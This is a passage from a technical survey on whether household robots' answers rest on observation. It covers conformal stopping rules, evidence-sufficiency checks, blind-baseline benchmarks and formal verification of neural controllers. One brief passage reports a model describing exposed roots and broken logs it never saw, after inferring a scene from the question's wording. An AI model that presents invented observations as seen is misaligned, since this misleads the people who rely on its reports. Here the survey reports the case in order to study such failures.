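Even when all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only whether answers are correct, not whether observations support them. The robot that always replies "dry" from its prior would meet a 90% target on the bathroom question. To reach the 98% that the elderly user needed, the developer would have to calibrate on bathroom-floor questions alone and set the allowed error rate to 2% or less.

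### Recalibrating and asking for help

The most direct response to a changed home or robot is to recalibrate, which requires new episodes with known answers. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) needed about four hours to label 400 examples of multi-step tasks, not counting collection time. A single household would take much longer to produce hundreds of questions, and they would all be about the same few rooms.

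Developers can also use labelled episodes to fine-tune the VLM. Fine-tuning on 300 HM-EQA questions raised success on the other 200 from 56.2% to 68.1%. But a developer can't use the same episodes to set the threshold. The VLM would do unusually well on questions it had trained on, so the threshold would be too strict for new ones.

If the new homes differ from the calibration homes in a known way, the developer may be able to reweight the old episodes. Suppose 80% of the calibration episodes come from flats and 20% from houses, but the robot will work equally often in both. Counting each flat episode as 0.625 and each house episode as 2.5 gives flats and houses equal total weight. Statisticians call this difference covariate shift, and *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) cites several methods for building prediction sets under it, including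 one for when the shift is unknown. Reweighting doesn't help if the calibration set has no episodes from the new kind of place, such as a hospital ward.

The agent can also ask a person when more than one answer remains. KnowNo, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help*, does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, a language model proposes several actions. KnowNo adds the option "not listed here" and uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose. The robot then fails only when the options it kept don't include the right action, so the coverage guarantee also applies to task completion.

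In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the robot planned correctly in 62%. With GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards the last options on the list, the guarantee still held, as the theory predicts. KnowNo again chose correctly in 87% of trials, but it had to ask for help in 86%.

This guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly. That is reasonable for the bowls, because the person knows which one they meant. It isn't reasonable when the owner calls from the office to ask whether the bathroom floor is wet, because the owner can't see the floor. The robot would need an answer from somebody in the house.

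When nobody can help, the robot could say that it doesn't know. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, include this option in a guarantee for language models that search for text over several turns. At each turn, their system, MiCP, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and stops if the samples agree closely enough. It divides the permitted errors unequally among the turns, so that it can answer easy questions early and keep searching on hard ones. At the last turn, it can add "Can't Answer" to the prediction set. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer if any sample did, and "Can't Answer" if none did. This would cover the runs that Ren and colleagues' robot ends with a guess, but Zhou and colleagues tested MiCP on text, and the set may still contain several answers.

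### Listing what must be known first

All the rules so far depend on how confident a model is. Another approach is to list the facts needed to answer the question, then search until the agent has found them all. If the owner asks whether there are more chairs in the kitchen than in the living room, the robot needs both counts. A VLM might be confident enough to stop after a clear view of the kitchen, but the living room count would still be missing.

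In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, Zhang (2026) developed this approach for text search in a system called CERTIFY. A language model that receives only the question breaks it into requirements. The system then searches for one requirement at a time, and a reader model judges whether a passage states the required fact. CERTIFY also checks that the passage is about the right person or thing, either by its title or by asking the reader model again.

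Horn rules connect the requirements and have the form "if a and b are known, then c follows". Starting from the facts it has found, CERTIFY applies the rules until they yield nothing new, which produces the Horn closure. If the closure contains the answer, the system answers from the smallest set of passages that yields it. If not, it abstains and names the missing fact. The rules matter because a list of links from a to c and from b to c doesn't show whether c requires both a and b or only one of them. A robot using such a list could compare the chairs after counting only one room.

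Zhang proves that CERTIFY answers only when its passages are sufficient, provided that the requirements are correct and it matches passages to them correctly. Unlike a coverage guarantee, this guarantee applies to each question separately, but nobody can confirm that the conditions hold for a particular question without checking the requirements and matches.

Zhang tested the system by pairing each question with a copy for which the passages that determine the answer had been deleted from the collection. A decision counts as right if the system answers the original correctly or abstains on the copy, so a system that always abstains scores 50%.

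| | CERTIFY, first dataset | CERTIFY, second dataset | HALT, first dataset | HALT, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals answered | 44.3% | 22.8% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Twins answered | 8.2% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Right decisions | 78.7% | 60.4% | 52.0% | 50.9% |

*HALT* (2026) similarly stops a search agent once a verifier has matched every expected claim to a retrieved sentence. In Zhang's adaptation, the verifier almost never matched every claim, which is the main risk of a strict list. CERTIFY also left more than half of the answerable questions unanswered. But when it abstained and Zhang could trace the deleted fact, it named that fact correctly 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice. A robot could use this information to decide where to drive next.

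Most of CERTIFY's answers to the twins came from false matches, often between a requirement and a passage about a related person or thing. A robot would have to match frames to requirements in the same way, so a misread frame could also produce a false match. A "no kettle" answer would have to require a completed search, whereas in text a single passage can state that something doesn't exist.

A developer could also train a model to recognise when the list is complete. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) gave a small text model the same question with increasing amounts of evidence, and trained it to abstain until the evidence was first sufficient. The model began answering at the right point for 80.7% of questions, compared with 78.1% for the best alternative. But it sometimes lost confidence when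 it received more evidence for the same answer, and kept its answer stable in only 71.9% of cases, compared with 90.4% for the same alternative. This would be a serious fault in a robot, which constantly collects redundant frames.

### Stopping in recent embodied agents

More capable models still stop in the wrong place. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on following written directions through buildings. In one run, the model reported a fire extinguisher beside a doorway and stopped 12.3 m from the goal, although it had come close enough earlier in the run. It succeeded on the same task in two other runs. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) classifies 5 of 18 failures as bad decisions to stop. The agents had followed essentially the right route but stopped at the wrong landmark with at least 380 permitted movements unused, so a larger step budget wouldn't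 have helped them.

Agents can also give up too early. *VLN-NF* (2026) sends agents to find objects that aren't where the instructions say, and describes agents that answer "not found" before exploring enough. To discourage this, its score takes into account how the agent explored before answering.

*CLOSER* (2026) comes closest to an evidence-based stopping rule for a moving robot. When the robot finds something that might be its target, a verifier can accept it, reject it or call it uncertain. Adding the "uncertain" verdict alone reduced stops at wrong objects to 8.7%, but the robot wrongly rejected 15.1% of real targets, often because it never got a better view. The verdict was much more useful when the system also steered the robot towards a more informative view, which reduced stops at wrong objects to 6.4% and wrong rejections to 9.3%.

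A robot that manipulates objects can apply a stricter rule before it acts. After something goes wrong, the framework in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) checks the physical conditions for a recovery, such as whether the gripper is still holding the object. For this check, it combines camera images, the object's motion relative to the hand and the gripper's sensor readings. If the evidence is insufficient, the result stays "unknown", which the system keeps distinct from "no". It sends the recovery instruction only when the evidence supports every condition.

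*Enter the Mind Palace* (2025) considers a robot with records from several days, which also has to decide when to stop searching them and start driving. The robot uses a language model to form a prediction set of areas where the object it is looking for might be. It stops searching its records when only one area is left, or when more records wouldn't improve its planned route. For example, if the kettle could be in the kitchen or the dining room, and the robot has to drive through the kitchen to reach the dining room, it can start driving without checking more records.

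## Testing whether a system's accuracy comes from observation

Once a developer has chosen a record, a way of exploring and a stopping rule, they can measure the whole system's accuracy on a benchmark. But a score of 60%, for example, doesn't by itself show how many questions the system would have answered correctly without exploring. To find out, the developer has to ask the same model the same questions with different amounts of evidence.

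### The same questions with different evidence

Suppose one question is "Which room is the kettle in?", with the kitchen, bathroom, hall and bedroom as options. The tester asks it under four conditions.

| Condition | What the answering model receives | What to compare its accuracy with |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The names of the four rooms | Chance, to see whether the options give the answer away |
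| Blind | The question and the options | Options only, to see how much general knowledge of houses helps |
| Own run | The same, plus frames from the agent's own exploration | Blind, to see how much exploring added |
| Replay | The same, but with frames from a route that passes the kettle | Own run, to see how much better exploration could add |

If the agent's own run scores no higher than the blind baseline, exploring hasn't helped it answer. If the replay scores no higher either, better exploration wouldn't help, because the problem is in the questions or in the model that answers them.

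How well a blind model can do depends on how predictable the answers are. If the kettle is in the kitchen in 80% of the test homes, a blind model can get 80% on that question by always choosing the kitchen. Let P(y | q) be the share of test places in which y is the right answer to question q. The best accuracy a blind model can expect over Q questions is then

(1/Q) Σ max P(y | q)

where the maximum is over the possible answers to each question. Most benchmarks ask each question about only one place, so testers can't calculate this figure and run a real model without images instead. The result is a lower limit, since a better guesser might score more.

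### Blind baselines since 2018

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) ran this test on EQA v1, the templated question set by Das and colleagues. The paper's version had 8,985 questions, and all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set. One baseline looked up the most common training answer to the same question, or to the most similar one. It scored 48.5%, compared with 17.2% for always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset.

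Four navigating agents scored between 43.1% and 53.6% when they started 10 steps from the object. From 50 steps away, they scored between 38.7% and 44.3%, and all four did worse than the lookup table of common answers. Anand and colleagues also gave a model the last five frames of an ideal route to the object, and it scored 56.5% at best. On this dataset, perfect navigation therefore improved accuracy by only about eight points over the lookup table.

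In response, *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) argued that testers should also measure how much closer the agent gets to its target. The blind agent answers well but navigates no better than random. This measure would expose an agent that never approaches the kettle, but not one that reaches it and then answers from its prior. *Look and Answer the Question* (Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik, 2022) examined the problem of answering from the prior by giving models black, random or mismatched images.

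Blind models remained competitive after large language models replaced the early systems. In OpenEQA's active setting, Majumdar and colleagues found that GPT-4 without images scored 35.5%, GPT-4V with frames from its own exploration scored 41.8%, and people scored 85.1%. The standard errors of the two model scores were 1.7 and 3.2 points, so the 6.3-point gap between them is less than two standard errors of the difference. GPT-4 with a scene graph in text form scored slightly below the blind model. Some GPT-4 agents declined up to 55% of the questions and so relied heavily on the blind model's guesses.

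Models also score almost as well without images as with them on other tests of spatial reasoning. In *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025), two leading models averaged 58.8% with images and 53.8% without them.

### Scoring navigation separately

The usual measure of navigation is the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent reaches its target. Garg and colleagues count a run as a success if the agent ends within 1.5 m of one particular object and that object fills at least 0.5% of the image. A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also takes detours into account:

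SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(ℓᵢ, pᵢ)

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the distance the agent travelled. In one of their examples the shortest route was 8.09 m and the agent travelled 10.75 m, so the run scores 0.75. A run that never reaches the target scores 0.

OpenEQA's efficiency score replaces S with the mark for the answer and measures paths in time steps. The agent no longer has to reach a destination, so it can answer without moving. In that case p is 0, the fraction is 1, and its mark is not reduced. A blind model's path-weighted score is therefore the same as its ordinary score.

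*Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (2026) compares agents on 184 of OpenEQA's active questions. Blind GPT-4o scored 35.9 for its answers. The paper doesn't give it a path-weighted score, but under the formula that would also be 35.9. This would put it ahead of two exploring agents with path-weighted scores of 23.4 and 33.3, although both had higher answer scores. The paper's own agent beat the blind model on both measures, scoring 55.9 for answers and 45.0 with path weighting.

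### Asking each question in two places

*Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) introduces PQB-EQA, a benchmark designed so that agents cannot score well by guessing. Every question appears in two environments with different right answers. For example, the houses to the southwest have cobwebs in one village and none in the other.

A blind model receives the same input in both environments. If it chooses the first answer with probability p, it is right with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other. Its average accuracy is 1/2 whatever p is, so knowing a lot about villages doesn't help.

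Balancing the answers over a whole dataset is weaker than balancing them for each question. If every test home has a kettle and none has a piano, a tester can get equal numbers of "yes" and "no" by asking about kettles and pianos equally often, but a blind model could still answer everything correctly. Varying the scenes isn't enough either. Shelton and colleagues found that only 5 of the 128 distinct questions in Gordon and colleagues' kitchen dataset were equally likely to be true or false.

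PQB-EQA has 424 question-environment pairs set in the video game Minecraft. The questions come from people playing games in which one player had to find out about a place that only the other could see. GPT-4o scored 50.7% without screenshots and 82.7% with screenshots from the runs of people who had answered the questions. If credit required getting both versions of a question right, GPT-4o with screenshots would score between 65% and 83%, while a model without screenshots that always gives the same answer to both versions would score zero.

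The screenshots make this a replay condition, so the result shows that the questions can be answered from images, but not that an agent could find those images. People took an average of 279 actions per question. Longer recordings may also be a clue that the answer is "no", because a player can stop at the first cobweb but has to search every house before answering "no". Shelton and colleagues don't report a test with blank screenshots, which could show whether length alone helps. The clue probably explains little of the gap, though, because GPT-4o did better on the other questions (86.1%) than on the yes-or-no ones (79.6%).

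### Answering Without Arriving

Garg and colleagues applied the full range of conditions to 800 questions about 200 routes in 53 simulated houses. The routes were split evenly among those passing through one room, two rooms, three rooms, and four or more. For each route, they used templates to turn the simulator's list of visible objects into multiple-choice questions, each citing the frames that should support its answer. The same small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered the questions in every condition below.

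| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.0% |
| Options only | 39.0% |
| Blind, with the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Own run, with no target reached | 45.5% |
| Stored copies of the cited frames | 58.5% |
| Replay of the route, then the cited frames | 57.4% |

A second agent, built on a model that specialises in scene graphs, shows why the share of questions answered matters. It answered only after declaring that it had arrived, so it gave usable answers to 128 of the 800 questions. It got 54 right, which is 42.2% of the questions it answered but 6.8% of all of them. It reached no targets either.

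The results broken down by question type show that the agent's frames made a difference, even though the blind model and the agent's own run nearly tied overall.

| Type of question | Number | Options only | Blind | Own run | Stored frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence across rooms | 131 | 51.9% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| Count over the whole route | 120 | 31.7% | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
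| Number of rooms visited | 116 | 32.8% | 28.4% | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| Existence | 113 | 31.0% | 57.5% | 40.7% | 73.5% |
| Whether an object left the view | 102 | 49.0% | 36.3% | 61.8% | 40.2% |
| Which room | 80 | 28.7% | 65.0% | 46.3% | 66.2% |
| Order of first sight | 73 | 60.3% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 74.0% |
| Counting | 65 | 24.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% | 50.8% |

After its own run, the agent gave 42 more correct answers than it did blind across four question types and 41 fewer across three others, for a net gain of one. Some of the losses may come from a difference in the prompts rather than from the images. The blind prompt named the target's room, while the prompt after the agent's own run did not, and accuracy dropped sharply on questions about which room something was in. A fair comparison would name the room in both prompts or in neither.

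### Three defects in the questions

Garg and colleagues found that four question types, which account for 397 of the 800 questions, are largely answerable from text. The clearest case is existence questions, where the model's accuracy without images rises from 31.0% with only the options to 57.5% with the question as well. One question was whether a toilet was visible in the kitchen. In a pilot run, an agent that hadn't moved correctly answered "no", and so did the model after a replay of 10.75 m.

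The evidence is weaker for questions about order. The benchmark has 175 questions with two options, which is exactly the combined number of questions about order and about objects leaving the view. If these are the same questions, random guessing would score about 50% on each type. The 60.3% score for order would then mean 44 correct answers, compared with about 36 from guessing.

The second defect is that questions about whether an object left the view don't cite the later frame where the object is missing. A model that reads the cited frames correctly may answer that the object never disappeared, which the benchmark marks wrong. That would explain why accuracy with the cited frames is only about 40%, worse than coin flipping. The 61.8% accuracy from the agent's own run isn't good evidence of observation either, because the agent hardly moved and the questions are about a different route.

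The third defect affects questions about how many rooms the route visited. The number of cited frames often equals the number of rooms, so a rule that counts the images and ignores their content scores 59.5%. The model scored higher, at 67.2% from stored frames and 68.1% from the replay. But a stronger rule, based on the published counts, answers "two" for one or two images and "four" for three or four, and gets 81 questions right, or 69.8%. That score is somewhat inflated because the rule is fitted to the test's own answers. Still, since a rule that ignores the images' content can match the model, the model's scores on these questions are no evidence that it used what the images showed.

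The model still does better with good evidence when the two question types with faulty frame selections are excluded. On the remaining 582 questions, it got 60.0% right with the stored frames, 50.3% blind and 45.2% after its own run.

### How far the result reaches

With 800 questions, an accuracy of 45.5% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. That figure assumes the answers are independent, but each house has about 15 questions, and an odd layout could affect all of them. If answers within a house had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 2.7 points. The 11.9-point gap between the own run and the replay would still be about three times the standard error of the gap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was largest on the longest routes, at 17.5 points, but with only 200 questions for each route length, the differences between lengths could easily be noise.

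The agent's failure to reach any target reflects the test's rules as well as the agent itself. A run ends after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, including turns on the spot, so an agent that looks around in 45-degree turns is stopped after one full circle. This rule ended 172 of the 200 runs, and half of all runs lasted nine actions or fewer. The agent also chose each action from the current image alone, with no memory of earlier ones.

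The replay takes the model along a good route and uses frames chosen because they matter for each question, whereas the agent's own frames were an evenly spaced sample. Testing the model on evenly spaced frames from the good route would separate the effects of route and frame selection, but Garg and colleagues didn't include that condition.

Their questions also concern events on the reference route, such as which object came into view first. An agent that explored the house well by another route could miss those events. An owner who wants to know where the kettle is doesn't care which route the robot took, so the own-run score may understate how useful an exploring agent would be at home.

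### Stronger agents

Other agents from 2026 navigate far better. SuperNav-1.5, by Guo and colleagues, reached 80% of its targets on one benchmark, with an SPL of 0.43. Small models can also learn to explore. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to search virtual worlds for glitches, such as floating objects or walls that a player can walk through. The model brought 72.3% of the glitches into view, compared with 88.7% for Gemini 4 Argon. But it recognised only 19.0% of the glitches it had triggered, compared with 61.3% for Gemini. The researchers therefore had Gemini review the recordings of six small explorers.

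Without further training, this system matched Gemini 4 Argon on OpenEQA's active questions and beat four other frontier models by 6.4 to 16.6 points. The next table shows how the gap between blind and exploring models on this benchmark has grown since 2024.

| System | Blind score | Score with exploration | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, 2024 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 6.3 |
| *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* | 35.9 | 55.9 | 20.0 |

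The rows use different models and not always the same questions, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. But the blind scores are almost the same, and the score with exploration is about 14 points higher in the second row, so the improvement probably comes from better use of observations. The near-tie in Garg and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence about the best current systems.

A large gap still doesn't show which answers depend on observation. In the second row, the blind score is 64% of the score with exploration. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) offers a way to find the questions that can be answered without looking. It ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, which suggests that most of the passes were luck. In one case, the model inferred a flood from the question's mention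 of rescue workers and a muddy channel, then described exposed roots and broken logs it had never seen.

### A checklist for testers

- Report navigation success, the answered share and accuracy over all questions as separate figures, and state what counts as arrival. In *Lost on Campus* (2026), the same model succeeded in 9.9% of 1,500 runs under a strict threshold and 34.1% under a looser one.
- Run the blind baseline several times with the same model and prompt as the full system, and remove any hint that the full system doesn't get. Compare each type of question with its own chance level.
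- Balance the answers to each question by asking it in places where the right answers differ. This also defeats systems that rely on the wording, as the fine-tuned models did on AbstainEQA.
- Give the model the same number of images for every question, then repeat the test with grey images in their place. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cites a case in which an apparent improvement in spatial reasoning survived that replacement.
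- Use many houses, and calculate the uncertainty by house. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two separate sets of answers, a tester needs about 1,600 independent questions in each, and more if many of them share a house.
- Place some objects in unusual rooms. A system that answers from its prior will say that the kettle is in the kitchen when it is in the bathroom. Wu, Jiang and Yang placed objects such as mailboxes and tripods at random spots and could paint them any colour. They did this to help agents adapt to a new house, but a randomly coloured mailbox would also make a good test question. Report these results separately from those for ordinary homes, where a robot is right to look for the kettle in the kitchen first.

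## What can be proved about the learned controller

The tests in the previous section show how a system performed in specific runs. A mathematical proof can cover every run of a given kind, including untested ones, which would be valuable for a robot that moves among people. Most such proofs concern the controller, which here is a trained neural network that turns observations into movements.

### Safe movement and true answers

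A proof about a robot's movement can't establish that its answer is correct. Suppose an engineer has proved that the robot will always reach the bathroom without hitting anything. The owner asks whether the floor is wet, and the robot drives there to check. If the floor is wet but the robot's VLM overlooks the water, the robot will answer "dry", which is false even though the proof holds. A correct answer doesn't require successful movement either, as Garg and colleagues' agent showed by answering questions without reaching a single target.

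A proof about movement can still rule out one source of error. The engineer could require the robot to finish within a metre of the bathroom floor, with its camera pointing at the tiles and the light on. If the robot provably does this, the owner knows that a wrong answer comes from how the system handled its camera frames, not from a failure to get there. Ran and colleagues found in tests that such errors are common even in strong models.

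### A property over a set of inputs

Neural-network verification starts with a property that should hold for every input in some set. For example, whenever the nearest obstacle is less than half a metre away, the controller should output a forward speed of at most 0.2 m/s. If X is the set of inputs, f the network and Y the set of forbidden outputs, the property is

x ∈ X ⟹ f(x) ∉ Y

A verifier has to account for every input. Testing a million inputs may find one that breaks the rule, but it can't rule out violations among the rest.

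Many verified networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If we know which units are passing their input through and which are outputting 0, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can check the property quickly. But there can be too many combinations to check one by one. The networks for ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have only 300 units each, but that gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

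*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact method that avoids trying most of these combinations. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the method lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and corrects the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a unit into its two cases only when corrections aren't enough, and it often needs few splits. On the ACAS Xu networks, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

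Occasional very long searches are probably unavoidable, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "a or not b or c", is satisfied.

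A network can represent such a list by taking each variable as an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when the example condition fails and 0 when it holds. To check that the inputs are 0 or 1, the network also includes a term for each variable, such as ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for a, which is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. All these terms can be 0 at once only if some choice of values satisfies every condition. A verifier that can decide whether the network's outputs can all be 0 at once therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

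### Bounds that are fast but loose

Faster methods calculate limits on the output without finding its exact range. Suppose a small controller sets the robot's speed, in metres per second, to

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1)

for an input x between 0 and 1. Up to x = 0.1, the speed equals x, and from there on it stays at 0.1. The true range is therefore [0, 0.1], and the speed never exceeds the limit of 0.2.

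The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a range for each term separately. The first term lies in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 0.9], so their difference lies in [−0.9, 1]. This range is correct, but it allows speeds of up to 1 m/s, so the verifier can't use it to confirm the limit. The range is too wide because the method treats the terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. A speed of 1 m/s would require x to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.1 in the second.

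One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller pieces. On a piece above 0.1 with width w, interval bounds give 0.1 ± w, so ten pieces of width 0.1 are enough to prove the limit. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so ten pieces for each of 128 inputs would make 10¹²⁸ combinations.

A better remedy is to bound each unit with straight lines that still contain x. Over the whole range, ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(x − 0.1) lies between the lines x − 0.1 and 0.9x. Substituting these gives

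0.1x ≤ y ≤ 0.1

which proves the limit without any splitting. The choice of line matters, because 0 is also a valid lower line for the second unit but only shows that y is at most 1. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, adjusts these lines automatically to tighten the result, and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose.

When the bounds are too loose to prove that the network follows the rule, the verifier should return "unknown". That verdict isn't evidence that the network breaks the rule. To show that, the verifier would need an actual input for which the network breaks it.

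### The networks verifiers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how many problems these methods can settle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 problems (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 and found a violation in the other 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered as a baseline, settled 1,551. The next table shows some of the networks in the competition.

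| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| MetaRoom | Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The largest network, VGGNet16, is weak evidence of what size the tools can handle. It contributed only 18 problems, some of which changed a single pixel, and the overall total of settled problems doesn't show how many of the 18 any tool solved. Size is also only part of the difficulty, because VLMs are built on transformers. The transformers in the competition are tiny because their proposers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The VLM in Garg and colleagues' test has 4 billion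 parameters, about 50,000 times as many as those transformers.

The tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a tool to output a proof whenever it reports that a property holds, so that a separate program could check it. Until then, an engineer who uses a verdict has to trust the tool that produced it.

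### From one decision to a whole trip

All these properties concern one decision, but a robot makes hundreds on a trip, and each affects what it observes next. To verify the closed loop, engineers calculate reachable sets. They take every position the robot might start from, work out every position it could reach after one step, and repeat. If none of these sets overlaps an obstacle, the robot is safe for the number of steps calculated. The exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so engineers use simpler sets that contain them.

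The excess in these sets can grow at every step. Suppose a robot is within 0.8 m of the centre line of a corridor whose walls are 1 m from that line. If e is its offset from the line, the controller moves it back by half of e at each step, so the new offset is e − 0.5e. The robot is within 0.4 m of the line after one step and within a millimetre after ten. Interval bounds again treat e and 0.5e as unrelated, so they give an offset of up to 0.8 + 0.4, or 1.2 m, after one step, which is inside the wall, and up to 46 m after ten. This method therefore can't prove that the robot is safe, even though it stays clear of the walls.

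A verifier can avoid the problem here by simplifying e − 0.5e to 0.5e before calculating any bounds. For real controllers, the equivalent is to analyse several steps together, which takes far more computation. The verifier can also work backwards from the obstacle and check whether any starting position could lead there.

Certificates avoid step-by-step calculation. A barrier certificate is a function B of the robot's state that meets three conditions. B is at most 0 at every permitted starting state, B is above 0 at every unsafe state, and if B is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the next step. In the corridor, B(e) = |e| − 0.8 works, because it is at most 0 at the start and above 0 at the walls, and halving the offset can't raise it. The robot can therefore never reach a wall.

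A barrier doesn't prove that the robot approaches the goal, since a robot that never moves also satisfies it. To prove that, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which is 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In the corridor, V(e) = |e| works because each step halves |e|.

Researchers usually can't guess such a function for a learned controller, so they train a second network to act as the certificate. They then use a verifier to check whether the conditions hold at every state in a region. VNN-COMP includes certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. One of them, the quadrotor benchmark in the table, uses a small neural network in place of the equations of flight, so a proof on this benchmark applies to the network's approximation of the aircraft.

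### The camera problem

In the corridor example, the controller received the robot's offset as a number, so the set of possible inputs was easy to define. A camera-based controller receives thousands of pixel values. To prove that it will behave properly in a bathroom the robot has never seen, someone would have to define the set of images the camera could capture there, and nobody can do that. The set of all possible combinations of pixel values would include those images, but almost all of them would be meaningless noise, for which no useful property is likely to hold.

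The usual compromise is to prove a result only for small changes to a known image. MetaRoom does this for camera movement, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering one metre of travel would take about 50,000 such proofs. Each proof also needs a detailed 3D scan of the room, which the robot doesn't have for a room it hasn't visited.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing, and replaces the camera with an image generator. The generator is a neural network trained on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch to produce a plausible image for any sideways position p and heading error θ. Two further inputs let the image vary in other ways, such as how much of a painted centre-line dash is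 visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough for existing verification tools.

They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the lowest and highest steering angle the controller could choose in each. From these angles and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next from each cell. This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it ends up near the centre within 16 seconds.

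These guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked how closely it could reproduce each training image, which is a sensible test but doesn't cover images missing from the training data. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because extreme values produced images with unwanted artefacts, and they left other weather and times of day for later work. The controller also received tiny grey images of 8 × 16 pixels, whereas the originals were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, according to Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*.

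Later work has moved to harder scenes. Cai, Fan and Bak introduced a test in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The test is divided into 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of distances and speeds. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) then combined several kinds of analysis to resolve the remaining cells.

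| Images and verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than half of the newly combined method's proofs for grey images, 3,774, came from working backwards from the collision. The "unsafe" cells make the controller look worse than it is, for two reasons. One failing start is enough to mark a whole cell unsafe. Also, the benchmark's car can slow by at most 7.93 m/s², so in about 32% of the starting states it is too close and too fast for any controller to stop it in time.

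For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generator with extra inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting. A proof over a range of those inputs therefore refers to a known range of conditions, which is an improvement on unexplained noise inputs. But they trained the generator on simulated images and state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

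They also had to replace the benchmark's attention-based network, which estimates the distance to the obstacle, with a convolutional one. In 10 GPU-hours, their method verified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with a small attention network, and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The original-size network estimated distance more than twice as accurately as the other two. A developer may therefore have to choose between a controller that estimates distance more accurately and one that is easier to prove safe.

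For a household robot, the generator would have to produce every image the robot might capture in a bathroom it hasn't seen. A developer could train the generator on thousands of other bathrooms, but couldn't prove that the unseen one resembles them. The generated views discussed earlier are weak evidence of what a room contains for the same reason.

### Perception contracts

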